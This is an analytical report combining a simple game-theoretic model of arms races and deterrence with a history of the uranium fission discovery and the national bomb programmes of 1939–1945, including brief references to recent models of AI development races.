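# Does the discovery of a dangerous technology by outsiders start an arms race, and can deterrence prevent or contain one?

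## The question, its terms and a simple model

Governments sometimes learn of a dangerous technology from someone other than their own weapons scientists, such as a university laboratory, a company, a rival that tests it or a third country. In 1939, physicists in several countries read in open journals that the uranium nucleus can split. In a hypothetical case, astronomers in rival states could pick up the same message from another civilisation. An *outsider* here is anyone who makes or reveals a discovery from outside the government weapons programme that reacts to it.

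In an *arms race*, two or more states build up a military capability in response to what the others do or are expected to do. Suppose several rival states learn of a dangerous technology through a *shared signal*, meaning evidence that reaches them all at about the same time, each knowing that the others have it too. No state has a head start, and if every government left the technology alone, all of them would save money and none would be weaker than before. Whether they must race anyway depends partly on the technology and partly on what each government expects of the others, and these two causes are easy to confuse.

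### What a discovery can prove

News about a technology can show that it works, how to make it, or that a rival already has it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) names the first two in *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways in which true information does harm. A "data hazard" comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An "idea hazard" comes from the general idea alone, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea, because he can work out the details. A demonstration that something is possible, even without details, also makes it more likely that somebody will repeat it. *Proof of feasibility* is evidence that a technology can work, without instructions for making it.

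News that a rival has the technology is about people, not nature. Historians struggle to separate its effect from that of proof of feasibility, because the two often arrive together. When a rival tests a weapon, a government learns both on the same day and may not itself know which one prompted its response. Governments also get weaker clues. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A government that sees foreign scientists stop publishing may likewise change its plans, even though it has learned no physics.

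### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the standard account of why states arm against their own wishes. A *security dilemma* arises when one state's measures for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Britain once needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that big threatened every country with a coast, a merchant fleet or colonies, whatever the British intended.

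Jervis explained the logic with Rousseau's stag hunt. A party of hunters can trap a stag, which they all like best, if they all stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others get nothing. In the arms version, each state ranks the outcomes from best to worst in this order: nobody arms, it alone arms, everybody arms, only the others arm. Each state will hold back if it expects the others to, and arm if it doesn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first two preferences are reversed, so each state would most like to be the only one armed. In a single round, the rational choice is then to arm, whatever the other side does.

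Governments do reason this way, but they sometimes overlook a possible outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author ranked the cases where only Britain built a line, only Russia did, and both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the case where neither did.

Jervis had contrasted two explanations of conflict in an earlier book, and a course note from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), summarises them. In the *spiral model*, a state punishes or threatens another, expecting this to improve its behaviour. The other state becomes frightened or angry and more hostile, the first concludes that it was too mild, and two states with small differences end up close to war. In the *deterrence model*, a state makes concessions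 in the same hope. The other state takes them for weakness, asks for more, and ignores the warning when the first finally means it. The spiral model implies conciliation and the deterrence model firmness, so the right policy depends on whether the opponent is merely afraid or is an aggressor.

A state's motives are hard to determine because the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, as Jervis (2001) observed in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*. If behaviour alone revealed the motive, he argued, governments would notice the security dilemma and try to deal with it. Historians have to go to the archives, and may not find the answer even there. Sympathy for the other side's fears does not always help either. On Jervis's account, British leaders who blamed the First World War on misunderstandings went on to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

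### Deterrence of use and deterrence of development

*Deterrence* means preventing an act by the prospect of retaliation (deterrence by punishment) or of failure (deterrence by denial). *Beyond deterrence*, an article on denial strategies, credits this distinction to Glenn Snyder's work of 1961. Schaub (2009) combines the two in one model, in which the adversary compares what it expects from complying with what it expects from defying. A threat of denial lowers the expected benefit of defiance, and a threat of punishment increases the expected harm. Either works if the adversary then expects defiance to be worse than compliance. The comparison therefore depends on the adversary's beliefs. Jervis warned in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that deterrence can go wrong when the two sides disagree about how much a threatened penalty would hurt or how likely it is.

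This report distinguishes between two kinds of deterrence. *Deterrence of use* prevents a state that has a weapon from using it. *Deterrence of development* prevents a state from building the weapon, by threatening its programme or the state itself. The second looks much harder to arrange. Everyone can see when a weapon has gone off, but a state that threatens a rival's development has to decide which point in years of laboratory work would trigger a response, when much of that work is secret and some of it is for innocent purposes. If the threat fails, the state that made it may carry out a *preventive attack*, a strike meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. The temptation to attack should be greatest during a *monopoly*, when only one state has the technology and no other can respond in kind.

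### A model with invented numbers

A small model helps to keep these pressures apart. All its numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

Two states each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a new weapon. Building costs 20. The technology works with probability *p*, for both states or for neither. If it works and only one state builds, that state gains 50 and its rival loses 100. If both build, their weapons cancel out and each state loses only the 20 it spent. The table gives the first state's expected result.

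| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −20 | 50*p* − 20 |
| **Do not build** | −100*p* | 0 |

Now let *q* be the probability, in the first state's judgement, that the rival builds. Building is worth 50*p*(1 − *q*) − 20 on average, and not building is worth −100*pq*. Subtracting the second from the first, building pays when

*p*(50 + 50*q*) > 20.

The first 50 is the gain from having the weapon alone. The 50*q* is the net effect of the rival. If the rival builds, that gain of 50 disappears, but having the weapon is worth 100 because it avoids being defenceless.

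If *p* is below 0.2, neither state builds, because the weapon is too unlikely to work to be worth building, even against a rival that is certain to build. If *p* is above 0.4, both build, because building is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to abstain. Between those values, each builds only if it thinks the other is likely enough to build. At *p* = 0.3, for instance, building is the better choice if *q* exceeds one third. The outcomes are then worth 0 if neither builds, −5 to a lone builder, −20 to each state if both build, and −30 to a state that abstains while its rival builds. This is the order of preferences in the stag hunt. If stronger evidence that the weapon will work raises *p* to 0.5, a lone builder expects to gain 5, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint, and the same two states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though their goals haven't changed.

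The railway memorandum also leaves out the case in which neither side builds, which amounts to assuming that *q* equals one. A government that assumes this will build at any *p* above 0.2.

A discovery can reveal three things, which affect the formula differently. Proof of feasibility raises *p*. Instructions lower the cost. If the cost falls from 20 to 10, both thresholds halve, and everybody builds at *p* = 0.3. News that a rival has the weapon raises *q* to one, and also raises *p* to one if the weapon evidently works.

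A shared signal raises *p* and *q* together. Suppose both governments start at *p* = 0.15, where nobody builds, and then one of them alone learns something that moves its estimate to 0.3. It knows that the rival is still at 0.15 and has no reason to build, so *q* is about zero, the left side of the formula is 15, and it doesn't build. If the same evidence appears in a journal instead, both governments move to 0.3 and each knows that the other has. Neither can now be sure that its rival will do nothing, and either will build if it puts the chance of the rival building above one third. So publishing a discovery can start a race that would not have started if only one side had known about it. Stronger evidence starts a race either way, but publication increases the incentive to build. At *p* = 0.5, a government expects to gain 5 by building if it alone knows the secret, and 30 if it is sure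 that its rival is building.

### Adding a deterrent, or a disaster

Suppose next that both states already own weapons that would survive whatever the new technology can do. A state that builds alone can no longer dictate terms, because the other can still retaliate. Say that the gain falls from 50 to 15 and the loss from 100 to 30. Building is now worthwhile only when *p*(15 + 15*q*) exceeds 20. This requires *p* to exceed 0.67 even if a government is certain that its rival is building, and *q* to exceed one third even if the technology is certain to work. Deterring use can therefore weaken the motive for development without anyone making a threat against development. Jervis reached much the same conclusion, arguing that states that can withstand a setback need not react to the first ambiguous sign. His example was the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme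 thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while its advocates foresaw catastrophe. In the model's terms, they disagreed about the size of the loss. If a new technology threatened the existing deterrent, the gain and loss would return to 50 and 100.

Jervis's other way out depends on defence having the advantage over attack. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next step is smaller still, and the race dies down. This is denial, which also works by reducing the gain and the loss.

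Threats against development add a penalty to the cost of 20. If a state is certain that the weapon works and that its rival is building, then building is worth 80 to it, and only an expected penalty above 80 will deter it. If it sees only a 50% chance that the threat will be carried out, the threatened harm must exceed 160. If it also believes that the threat will stop its rival, *q* drops to zero and an expected penalty of just over 30 is enough. A threat can therefore be much milder when a state believes it will stop everyone than when the state suspects it will stop only itself. Sabotage is a form of denial that lowers the chance of success. To deter a state that is certain of both the weapon and its rival, sabotage would have to ruin more than four programmes in five.

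In the second variant the weapon is dangerous to everybody. The gain and loss return to their original values, but if the technology works, each builder adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which every state loses 500. The risk from the rival's weapon is the same whatever the first state does, so it doesn't affect that state's choice. The state's own weapon adds an expected loss of 50*p*, which cancels the gain from having the weapon alone. Building is then worthwhile only if 50*pq* > 20, or *pq* > 0.4. Fear of the rival is the only reason left to build, and it may well be enough. If the weapon is sure to work and both states build, each ends up at −120, compared with zero if neither builds.

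The same formula gives the risk of disaster needed to stop a race. With *p* = 1, building is worthwhile whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 6 points per builder. Between 6 and 16 points, whether it is worthwhile depends on what the rival does. Above 16 points, it is not worthwhile even if the rival is certain to build. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three regions in a much more elaborate model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop a technology, while safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the risk of a common disaster grows as the technology gets further ahead of safety research. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are stable when it is middling, and only restraint is stable when it is high. The firms are profit-seeking AI companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the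 results might carry over to competition between the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of firms, also has the middle case: at high disaster risk, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the idea to two governments that choose between racing and a moratorium on *superintelligence*, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in all strategically important fields. Losing control of it would hurt both, and in the model racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The paper concludes that self-interest could be enough to bring about a moratorium. That is possible, but only if both governments believe in the danger. Suppose in the simple model that the weapon is sure to work and that one government puts the chance of disaster at 2 percentage points per builder instead of 10. That government builds whatever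 the other does. The other fears the disaster as much as before, but it is now certain to face a rival, so it builds too.

### Mutual fear and the value of talk

In the model so far, each state knows the other's costs. *Arms Races and Negotiations*, by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström (2004), drops that assumption. It uses the same table of results as above, with letters instead of numbers for the cost of building, the gain from building alone and the loss from going without. Each government's cost is private because it includes things outsiders cannot see, such as the prestige a leader would enjoy or the other uses he has for the money. Nearly all governments would prefer that nobody arm, but a very few have costs so low that they will arm whatever the other does.

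Those few can be enough to make an arms race certain. Suppose the loss is 100, the gain is only 5, and each government's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 (these numbers are invented too). The tenth of possible governments with costs below 5 build regardless. Every government therefore faces at least a one-in-ten chance that its rival will build, which makes building the better choice for the 29 per cent with costs below 14.5. When the chance is 29 per cent, building is better for 65 per cent of governments, and when it is 65 per cent, building is better for all of them. Baliga and Sjöström call this a multiplier effect and prove that it can continue until every government builds, however small the group that starts it. It stops if low-cost governments are rare enough compared with the rest that a moderately peaceful government thinks it unlikely to meet one.

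This resolves a puzzle in the older theory, since rational states in a stag hunt that know each other's preferences should be able to agree on the stag. Baliga and Sjöström read Jervis as blaming the spiral on actors who fail to understand it. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) reads him differently and treats the dilemma as the spiral's rational foundation. When costs are private, a race can start without any such misunderstanding, because sensible people cannot rule out that the other side is the exception.

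In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk can make an arms race much less likely even if it binds nobody. This is surprising, because every government, peaceful or not, wants the other to stay unarmed and so has reason to sound friendly. Talk works because governments of middling toughness care most about matching what the other does. In equilibrium, these governments send a hawkish message, while the peaceful majority and the very tough both send a dovish one. If both messages are hawkish, both governments hold back, because each has shown that it is not very tough. If one is hawkish and the other dovish, both governments arm. If both are dovish, peaceful governments hold back and very tough ones arm in secret, so a peaceful government is occasionally badly deceived. If the very tough are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

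The historical examples they cite are mixed. Churchill proposed a naval holiday for 1913, and the Germans refused. The Anglo-German naval accord of 1935 limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British, but Hitler did not intend to keep to it. They suggest that both sides may have been sincere about the test ban treaty of 1963.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the governments' private costs are independent and no common event moves them. A published discovery is a common event, so the result may not fully carry over. They contrast their work with that of Carlsson and van Damme, whose players each get a slightly blurred view of the same facts. Under certain conditions, such players choose whatever does better against an opponent who is equally likely to do either thing. In the simple model, that means building as soon as *p* passes about 0.27, which removes most of the range in which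 restraint was possible. A coordination problem can therefore lead to a race in either model. Baliga and Sjöström also note that talk is useful in a stag hunt but useless in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which in the simple model begins at *p* = 0.4. If that is right, diplomacy should come early, while the evidence is still doubtful and governments are least likely to think the matter worth a conference.

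### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is time. The two states decide once and simultaneously, so there is no monopoly and no occasion for a preventive attack, and neither state can watch the other and respond. Jervis thought this mattered a good deal, because inspection gives warning, and if states break one large bargain into many small ones, each risks little by trusting the other at any step. By contrast, when Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their progress for a while, restraint became harder to sustain, since a cheat could build a longer lead before the rival noticed.

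A state that is already ahead may also have reasons to go slowly. Bostrom argues that a country with utter superiority in conventional weapons might be making a mistake if it rushed to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could, because the secret would leak and the country would lose its advantage. The model doesn't capture this because no side in it starts ahead.

The model also leaves out bargaining. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, begin from the argument that rational parties who can negotiate freely should always find a settlement better than a destructive fight. This argument holds only if the parties know the relevant facts and can compensate one another, which is rarely true of rivals with a secret weapons programme. Domestic politics appears in the model, if at all, as part of the cost of building, but an army, an industry or an ambitious scientist may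 want the programme for reasons unrelated to any rival.

Finally, *p* and *q* are beliefs. A government can start a programme because of a technology that does not work, or because of a rival that is doing nothing, and the formula will be satisfied all the same. That makes it necessary to ask of each historical case what the decision-makers thought they knew, and when. The same five questions go to every case in the sections that follow:

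1. Who made the discovery, and was that person or body an outsider?
2. Which governments learned of it, and when?
3. What did it prove: that the technology works, how to make it, or that a rival had it?
4. Did governments answer the discovery itself, or a belief about what a rival was doing?
5. Did deterrence stop states from building the technology, from using it, or from neither?

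## Uranium fission, 1938 to 1945: one published discovery and several national programmes

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium among the products. Chemists expected such experiments to yield elements close to uranium in weight, but a barium atom weighs only about half as much. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled from the Nazis to Sweden, and she discussed the puzzle with her nephew Otto Frisch. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, Meitner and Frisch (1939) proposed that the nucleus had split in two, and they called this fission. The fragments together weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the lost mass turns into energy. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, a comparison of the early reactor programmes, puts the yield of each split at millions of times that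 of any known chemical reaction. A bomb also requires a chain reaction, because every split needs a neutron to start it. If each split releases two or three neutrons, these can split further nuclei, and the reaction can multiply through the whole mass in an instant.

The discovery of fission came unusually close to being a shared signal, because physicists in several countries learned of it within weeks. The Berlin paper came out on 6 January 1939 and reached Paris ten days later, on the day that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr landed in New York with the news. By the end of the month physicists in Copenhagen, Paris, New York, Washington and Baltimore had split uranium themselves. In *Nuclear Fission*, a study of reactions to the discovery, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) tell how Luis Alvarez of Berkeley read about it in the *San Francisco Chronicle* while having his hair cut, and ran out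 before the barber had finished.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933, years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought, correctly at the time, that his reaction was unworkable.

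Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs what happened when fission made a chain reaction plausible. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris group he correctly assumed was working on fission. He said that physicists in New York might propose to stop publishing and that he would cable if they did. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!". Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

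Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing in separate experiments. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, persuaded Fermi to delay the Columbia papers, and on 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to join, and Bohr went along despite his doubts, but the French had not agreed.

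Joliot's group refused for several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he needed to be first in order to raise money for the industrial reactors he wanted to build. The French could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting, and they expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already announced the French result. Joliot's final answer was to publish now. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is.

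The physicists also faced a stag hunt. Many would have agreed not to publish if everyone else did the same, but a laboratory that kept quiet while others published would lose both credit and funding. Szilard thought Joliot would have to agree if the physicists in New York kept withholding their results, because they would know his results and he wouldn't know theirs. Szilard's colleagues weren't willing to try it.

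Weart thinks the scheme nearly succeeded and that its failure was disastrous. But a pact would probably have gained only months. German chemists had discovered fission, and German physicists could count neutrons themselves. In June 1939 one of those physicists, Siegfried Flügge, published an article in a German journal explaining that a large enough mass of uranium would explode, which alarmed physicists abroad.

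Secrecy worked better when it covered details. Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, while Americans kept publishing for most of another year. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactor design in February 1940. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which determines whether graphite can slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but gave way when a senior colleague at Columbia also asked. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium without realising what it could be used for. After protests, including some from Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded the journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists.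 Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without any government involvement.

Withholding the carbon figure may have mattered a good deal. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the same quantity, got it wrong and ruled out graphite as a moderator. The German programme then depended on heavy water, which it could never get enough of. In Bostrom's terms, the physicists contained this data hazard quite well after failing to contain the idea hazard.

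### Germany

Within days of the French paper, scientists alerted two branches of the German government. On 24 April 1939 the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office that nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than any existing one. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, they added that the first country to use it would have an "unsurpassable advantage". So they were thinking about rivals, though they cited no foreign programme. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, wrote separately to the Ministry of Education. On 29 April a conference in Berlin recommended securing all uranium stocks in the country and banning exports.

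When the war began, Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, took over the work, seized the ministry's uranium and put the physicist Kurt Diebner in charge. It could also release physicists from military service, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Germany was then the only great power with a military office devoted solely to nuclear fission, according to Badash and colleagues. An observer in September 1939 might reasonably have expected Germany to build the bomb.

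The army changed its mind two years later. On 5 December 1941, with German forces stuck outside Moscow, the responsible official told the institutes that their work could be justified only if it was certain to have an application in the foreseeable future. The scientists replied that bombs were possible in principle but would take enormous resources and wouldn't be ready soon. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, the army reasonably concluded that the work should continue in the laboratory but not in factories. The army cut its funding and handed control back to the civilian Reich Research Council.

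In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist in the German project, told the armaments minister Albert Speer that Germany could not enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved a few construction projects, including a reactor bunker. Reed calls the day of the meeting pivotal, but a biographical essay, *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, argues that the meeting only confirmed the army's earlier decision, which fits the dates better. Moral objections don't seem to have mattered much, although *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) reports that Heisenberg was glad to escape the choice between building a bomb and risking his life by refusing.

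There is little sign that German leaders feared an Allied bomb. After the German surrender, the British interned ten of the German scientists in a country house and secretly recorded their conversations. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) warns against reading too much into the transcripts, but cites a passage in which one of the scientists tells Heisenberg he is surprised that they had known nothing about the American preparations. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

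### Britain and France

The French paper also alarmed George Thomson of Imperial College, London, and on 26 April 1939 a British minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the uranium they could from Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had some of the largest supplies. Interest then faded. The government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, did not think anyone could make a bomb. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at Birmingham, hesitated in June before publishing a paper on critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium that can explode. He went ahead because he thought a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely, and because it seemed impracticable to separate out the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of the natural metal.

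In early 1940 Peierls and Frisch, who had also moved to Birmingham, asked what would happen if somebody separated uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated that a bomb would need about a pound of pure uranium-235. It would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy the centre of a big city. Other physicists had thought a bomb would need tons of uranium, and had left building one to the next generation.

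Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone in Germany had had the same idea. But all the theoretical data were in print, and a separation plant might be too small to attract attention. They proposed watching German purchases of uranium and locating Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what they thought was the best separation method. They also warned that their report must stay secret, since a rumour might set a German scientist thinking along the right lines.

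The government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to check the idea. The MAUD Committee (1941) began with "more skepticism than belief" and ended by recommending the bomb as a matter of the highest priority. It now estimated that each bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and would equal 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant costing some £5 million could make three bombs a month, and the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The members knew that Germany was collecting heavy water, but this was weak evidence of a bomb programme because they had concluded that heavy water had little immediate military use. They stressed instead that their approach would occur to "any capable physicist". They also argued, independently of the German threat, that no nation would risk being without such a weapon even if the war ended before the bomb was ready.

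Churchill's government approved the project in the autumn of 1941. But Britain was short of labour and within range of German bombers, and it did not build the plant during the war. In 1943 its scientists joined the American project.

France fell to Germany before it had to decide whether to build a bomb. French scientists approached their government about fission in April 1939, and Joliot's group thought mainly of power stations. In March 1940 the French secured all the heavy water available at the Norsk Hydro plant in Norway. Three months later the German army reached Paris, and two of Joliot's collaborators escaped to England with the heavy water.

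### The United States

American officials heard about fission before the April paper. On 17 March 1939 Fermi told naval officers in Washington that a chain reaction might yield a power source or an explosive. The navy was more interested in submarines that didn't need oxygen, and offered $1,500 for research.

Szilard next wanted to keep the Congo's uranium out of German hands, so he enlisted Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen. The plan grew into a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. The letter warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. It asked for an official to keep in touch with the physicists, but not for federal money. Near the end, it mentioned that Germany had stopped the sale of uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Germany had hardly any programme when it restricted exports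 as a precaution, but the restriction was now evidence in Washington of a German bomb. The security dilemma was at work before either government had spent much.

The economist Alexander Sachs delivered Einstein's letter on 11 October. Roosevelt allegedly replied that Sachs wanted to make sure the Nazis didn't blow them up. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee, which obtained $6,000. Badash and colleagues suspect that without further prodding of the committee, the letter might have had little effect, and they think a bomb project was likely even without Einstein. The sums Reed records show how slowly the government moved.

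| Date | Amount | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| March 1939 | $1,500 | Fermi's talk to the navy |
| October 1939 | $6,000 | Einstein's letter |
| Summer 1940 | $140,000 | Promising measurements on carbon |
| June 1941 | $241,000 | A first review by the National Academy of Sciences |
| November 1941 | $80–130 million (estimated cost) | The MAUD report and a third academy review |
| By the end | nearly $2 billion | The full project |

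The jump in 1941 needs an explanation beyond fear of Hitler, which was not new. According to OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, part of a US government history, Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, received a draft of the British report in July 1941, days after an American review had disappointed him. On 9 October he described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported in November that fission explosives might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years, and that bombs might be available in quantity in three or four years if the country made every possible effort. Bush passed the report on to Roosevelt on 27 November, and Roosevelt accepted its recommendations. Bush's administrators met to discuss reactors on 6 December, the day before Japan attacked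 Pearl Harbor.

Roosevelt committed the United States to serious work on an atomic bomb before the country was at war. Entering the war sped up the work, and in March 1942 he wrote that time was "very much of the essence". The army took over that summer and in September gave command of what became the Manhattan Project to Leslie Groves, who had been supervising military construction across the country.

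### The Soviet Union and Japan

Soviet physicists also read the new results in *Nature*. Igor Tamm reportedly told his students that the results meant a bomb could destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. The Academy of Sciences set up a uranium commission in 1940, but the German invasion in June 1941 scattered the laboratories, and the physicists turned to more urgent war work.

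In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium occasionally splits without any neutron from outside, and they announced this in an American journal. In early 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, searched the Western journals in a university library in Voronezh for responses from foreign physicists. He found none, nor anything else on fission, and the well-known physicists in the field no longer appeared in the journals. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

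Flerov's letter is an especially clear example of Bostrom's point that concealing an idea can reveal its value. American physicists had kept the carbon figure from the Germans, but Flerov could tell from the absence of fission papers in the journals that there was something to hide. It is hard to say how much his letter achieved, because Soviet agents in London had been reporting on the MAUD Committee's work since the autumn of 1941. Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge early the next year, but the work remained small until August 1945.

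Japan started later, in 1940, when Takeo Yasuda, an army aviation general, had one of his officers look into nuclear explosives. The following year the army commissioned research from the physicist Yoshio Nishina in Tokyo. The navy convened a committee of physicists in 1942. After several months they reported that a bomb was possible in principle, but that Japan could not make one in time for the war and that even the United States would probably find it too difficult. The navy later paid for a small project in Kyoto anyway. Nishina's group tried to separate uranium isotopes, with little success, until American incendiary bombs burned its apparatus in April 1945.

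### Did the discovery cause the race?

The discovery clearly caused research. By the end of April 1939, German scientists had written to two parts of their government, a British minister was looking for uranium, and Germany was restricting uranium exports. But these steps cost little and were far from an arms race. Bohr said that same month that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. Only one country made such an effort by 1945, and it began more than two years after he said this.

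Fear of Germany explains only part of the support for fission research, although it is the usual explanation and the American Institute of Physics guide *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* attributes the funding and institutional support entirely to it. Fear certainly explains why refugees such as Szilard, Frisch and Peierls pressed so hard, but it doesn't explain the timing, since it had produced only $6,000 in October 1939. By 1941 there was stronger evidence that a bomb would work. In the previous section's model, a state likewise doesn't build when *p* is very low, even if it is sure that its rival will. The MAUD report raised *p*, and *q*, the expected chance that the rival would build, was already high.

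It was high largely because so much of the physics was public. The decisive calculation was secret, and in the model a government that alone knows a secret expects its rival to do nothing. But Frisch and Peierls couldn't assume that only their side knew the result. Everything they had used was published, so they had to allow for the possibility that a German had made the same calculation.

Scientific judgement explains part of the difference between the two sides. Bothe's mistake led the Germans to rule out graphite, and Heisenberg saw no practical way to enrich uranium while the British and Americans were studying several. The state of the war probably mattered more, because the two governments received fairly similar forecasts in the winter of 1941–42. American reviewers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, and German scientists said that one was possible but not soon.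 Germany was counting on a short war and had no use for a weapon that might arrive in 1945, whereas the United States could plan for a long war. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival, and Japan's physicists, like Germany's, expected the war to end before anyone had a bomb.

A country needed money and industrial capacity to act on a favourable forecast. Britain had the best analysis in the world in 1941 but couldn't spare the factories. Germany is a less clear case, since PBS describes its spending on rockets as comparable to that of the Manhattan Project. It had the resources for one enormous gamble and chose rockets. It is doubtful that the same money would have produced a bomb, given that Allied air raids drove the main physics institute out of Berlin from 1943 onwards.

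Fission was discovered on the eve of war by coincidence. Fermi's team in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without noticing, and Pearson (2015) argues in *On the belated discovery of fission* that a run of such oversights delayed the discovery and probably altered history. Had Fermi noticed, the same governments would have received the news in peacetime. They might have been just as slow to fund the work, but Germany would have had five more years to reconsider.

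An arms race needs at least two states that respond to each other, and it is hard to find two that did so for most of the war. The American project accelerated in the months when Germany was giving up on a bomb, and Germany was not responding to any other state. The Americans were therefore in what the researcher Haydn Belfield would call a mistaken race. The Soviet programme comes closer to the definition, because Flerov and the spies were reporting on a real bomb project.

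### What the Americans found in Strasbourg

Groves sent the Alsos mission into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out what the Germans had done. In late November 1944 it raided the Strasbourg office of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a senior member of the German project, and captured his letters and files. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that Paul Rosbaud, a spy in Berlin, had already heard of the German decision at a gathering of physicists in June 1942, but this is a popular account and needs some caution. Even if his report reached London, officials there would have found it hard to tell from a deception.

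The work in America went on. Groves wanted firmer proof, and he got it in April 1945, when Alsos captured the last German reactor and found that it had never sustained a chain reaction. By then the project no longer depended on the German threat, because the war with Japan continued and the plants in Tennessee and Washington State were already producing uranium-235 and plutonium. In the model, a state that has spent most of the cost of 20 saves little by stopping, so finishing the weapon is worthwhile at almost any *p*, whatever the rival does. The MAUD Committee anticipated this in 1941, when it wrote that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first.

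Joseph Rotblat was one of the few scientists who left the bomb project. He was a Polish physicist who had worked on the bomb in Liverpool and moved to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. That March, by his own account, he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned late in the year that the Germans had given up their own bomb project, he asked to go home. In a 1985 essay he recalled why his colleagues stayed. Most were curious whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few agreed with him but feared that leaving would hurt their careers.

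Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) recounts that after Hiroshima the project's publicists emphasised the race with Germany because it was dramatic and seemed to justify the American effort. It adds that the scientists who lobbied for the bomb between 1939 and about 1944 sincerely believed in the German threat.
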